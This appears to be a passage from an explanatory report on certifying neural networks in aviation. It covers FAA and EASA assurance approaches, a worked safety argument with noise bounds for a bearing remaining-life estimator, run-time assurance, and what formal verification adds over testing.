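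The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. One of these is a small level D neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company's initial submission described the network, its training data and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA then approved a method for showing compliance.

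The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluating the finished system. The FAA has proposed six characteristics that applicants should use to write requirements and gather evidence. One is sensitivity, the change in the output when an input is perturbed. A certified bound gives an upper limit on this change for a stated set of inputs, so it would suit the FAA's approach well.

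FAA-sponsored research also looks at the system around the network. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical system that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. They organise their safety argument around three properties, defined roughly as follows: intent (the requirements describe what people need), correctness (the product meets those requirements) and innocuity (anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm). The report is not FAA policy, but the FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit.

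### An assurance argument for the bearing estimator

An assurance argument connects evidence to a safety claim. Suppose an airline reads a bearing's RUL estimate every 20 flight cycles and replaces the bearing if the estimate is 35 cycles or less. In tests, the network overestimates by at most 10 cycles without noise, and a verifier has proved that noise can raise the estimate by at most 5. If the estimate is above 35, the true remaining life is above 35 − 10 − 5 = 20 cycles, so the bearing should last until the next reading. In general, the replacement threshold T has to satisfy

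T ≥ cycles between readings + largest overestimate without noise + largest increase from noise.

This formula justifies the tolerance. With a threshold of 35, the tolerance allows noise to raise the estimate by up to 5 cycles, and any larger increase could leave a failing bearing in service. Noise that lowers the estimate does not affect this safety claim.

The limit of 5 cycles holds only for sensor errors within the verified noise range. To justify that range, engineers need calibration records for the installed sensors and an allowance for drift between calibrations.

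Supporting a stability claim for each operating condition takes more windows than supporting one overall. Suppose the bearing runs at four loads, three temperatures and three stages of wear, which makes 36 combinations. A thousand proofs on independent windows support an overall stability claim of 99.7%, as calculated earlier. Spread evenly, those windows give each combination only about 28, which supports a claim of about 90% (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). A 99% claim for each combination would take about 300 windows per combination, or 10,800 in total.

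*Sensor monitoring* has to detect when the assumptions behind the proof stop holding. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment. If the bearing's monitor finds a faulty sensor, the airline can ignore the estimate and return to a fixed replacement schedule. For systems in flight, Cofer describes a similar arrangement called run-time assurance. In a collision-avoidance demonstration, software assessed plans from a neural network and a backup planner and selected which to follow.

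The airline also needs a plan for cases the verifier cannot prove. If the verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can retrain the network, improve the sensors or raise the threshold. If the verdict is "unknown", they can replace the estimate with l, the certified lower limit for the box around the new window. The noise-free window lies inside this box, so the network's noise-free estimate is at least l and the true remaining life is at least l − 10. If the airline keeps the bearing only when l is above 30, the bearing again has more than 20 cycles left. Loose bounds then cause early replacements but do not weaken the safety claim.

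However, the largest overestimate, 10 cycles, comes from test data, and no verifier has proved that overestimates on new windows will stay within it. The whole argument is therefore statistical, even though one of its steps is a proof.

### Maintenance advice and use in flight

The amount of evidence needed depends on how people use the estimate. EASA proposes that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without this check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Under this principle, a RUL estimate that only prompts extra inspections would need little evidence. An estimate that lets the airline skip inspections would need much more, although both are maintenance advice on the ground.

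Cofer lists equipment health monitoring for dispatch, the decision whether an aircraft may depart, among possible uses of machine learning. A wrong estimate could let an aircraft with a failing part take off within the hour. If pilots see the estimate during flight, an underestimate is also a safety concern because it could cause an unnecessary diversion. The requirement then needs a justified lower tolerance as well as an upper one.

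A maintenance computer can take several minutes on a difficult window, but a pilot may need an answer in seconds. Engineers would have to complete most proofs before the flight or certify a fast bound calculation for the aircraft's computer. The approval would also cover the differences between the verified network and the running software.

In Cofer's proposal, black-box testing against the requirements could be enough for level D. More critical uses would initially require a simple network with a few well-defined sensor inputs, and a justification that it has no unintended behaviour. Formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing could provide that justification. The bearing networks have hundreds of inputs, so they may be too complex for the most critical uses.

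### How much does a proof add?

Supporters of formal methods argue that these methods find problems that tests can miss. Cofer reports that his team used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis showed that, as expected, the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but that it did not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. Kirov, in the 2026 keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, expects formal methods to play a large role in assuring the safety of machine learning on aircraft.

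A local proof covers only a small part of the system. Paul and colleagues argue that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical uses, because the safety argument has to connect the model's behaviour and data to hazards in the whole aircraft. Even a perfectly stable bearing estimator is dangerous if its training data omit a common type of wear. The example of the cruising-altitude network suggests that approval of low-criticality functions can rest on less demanding evidence.

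Under the threshold formula, even a proof that noise has no effect would lower the threshold only from 35 cycles to 30, because the 10 cycles of ordinary error would remain. But without a bound on the effect of noise, the airline could not justify either number. Random tests are a poor substitute, since they greatly underestimated the worst-case error in the fuel-injection study. The proof matters most when the estimate replaces an inspection, because the bearing may then go unchecked until the next reading.
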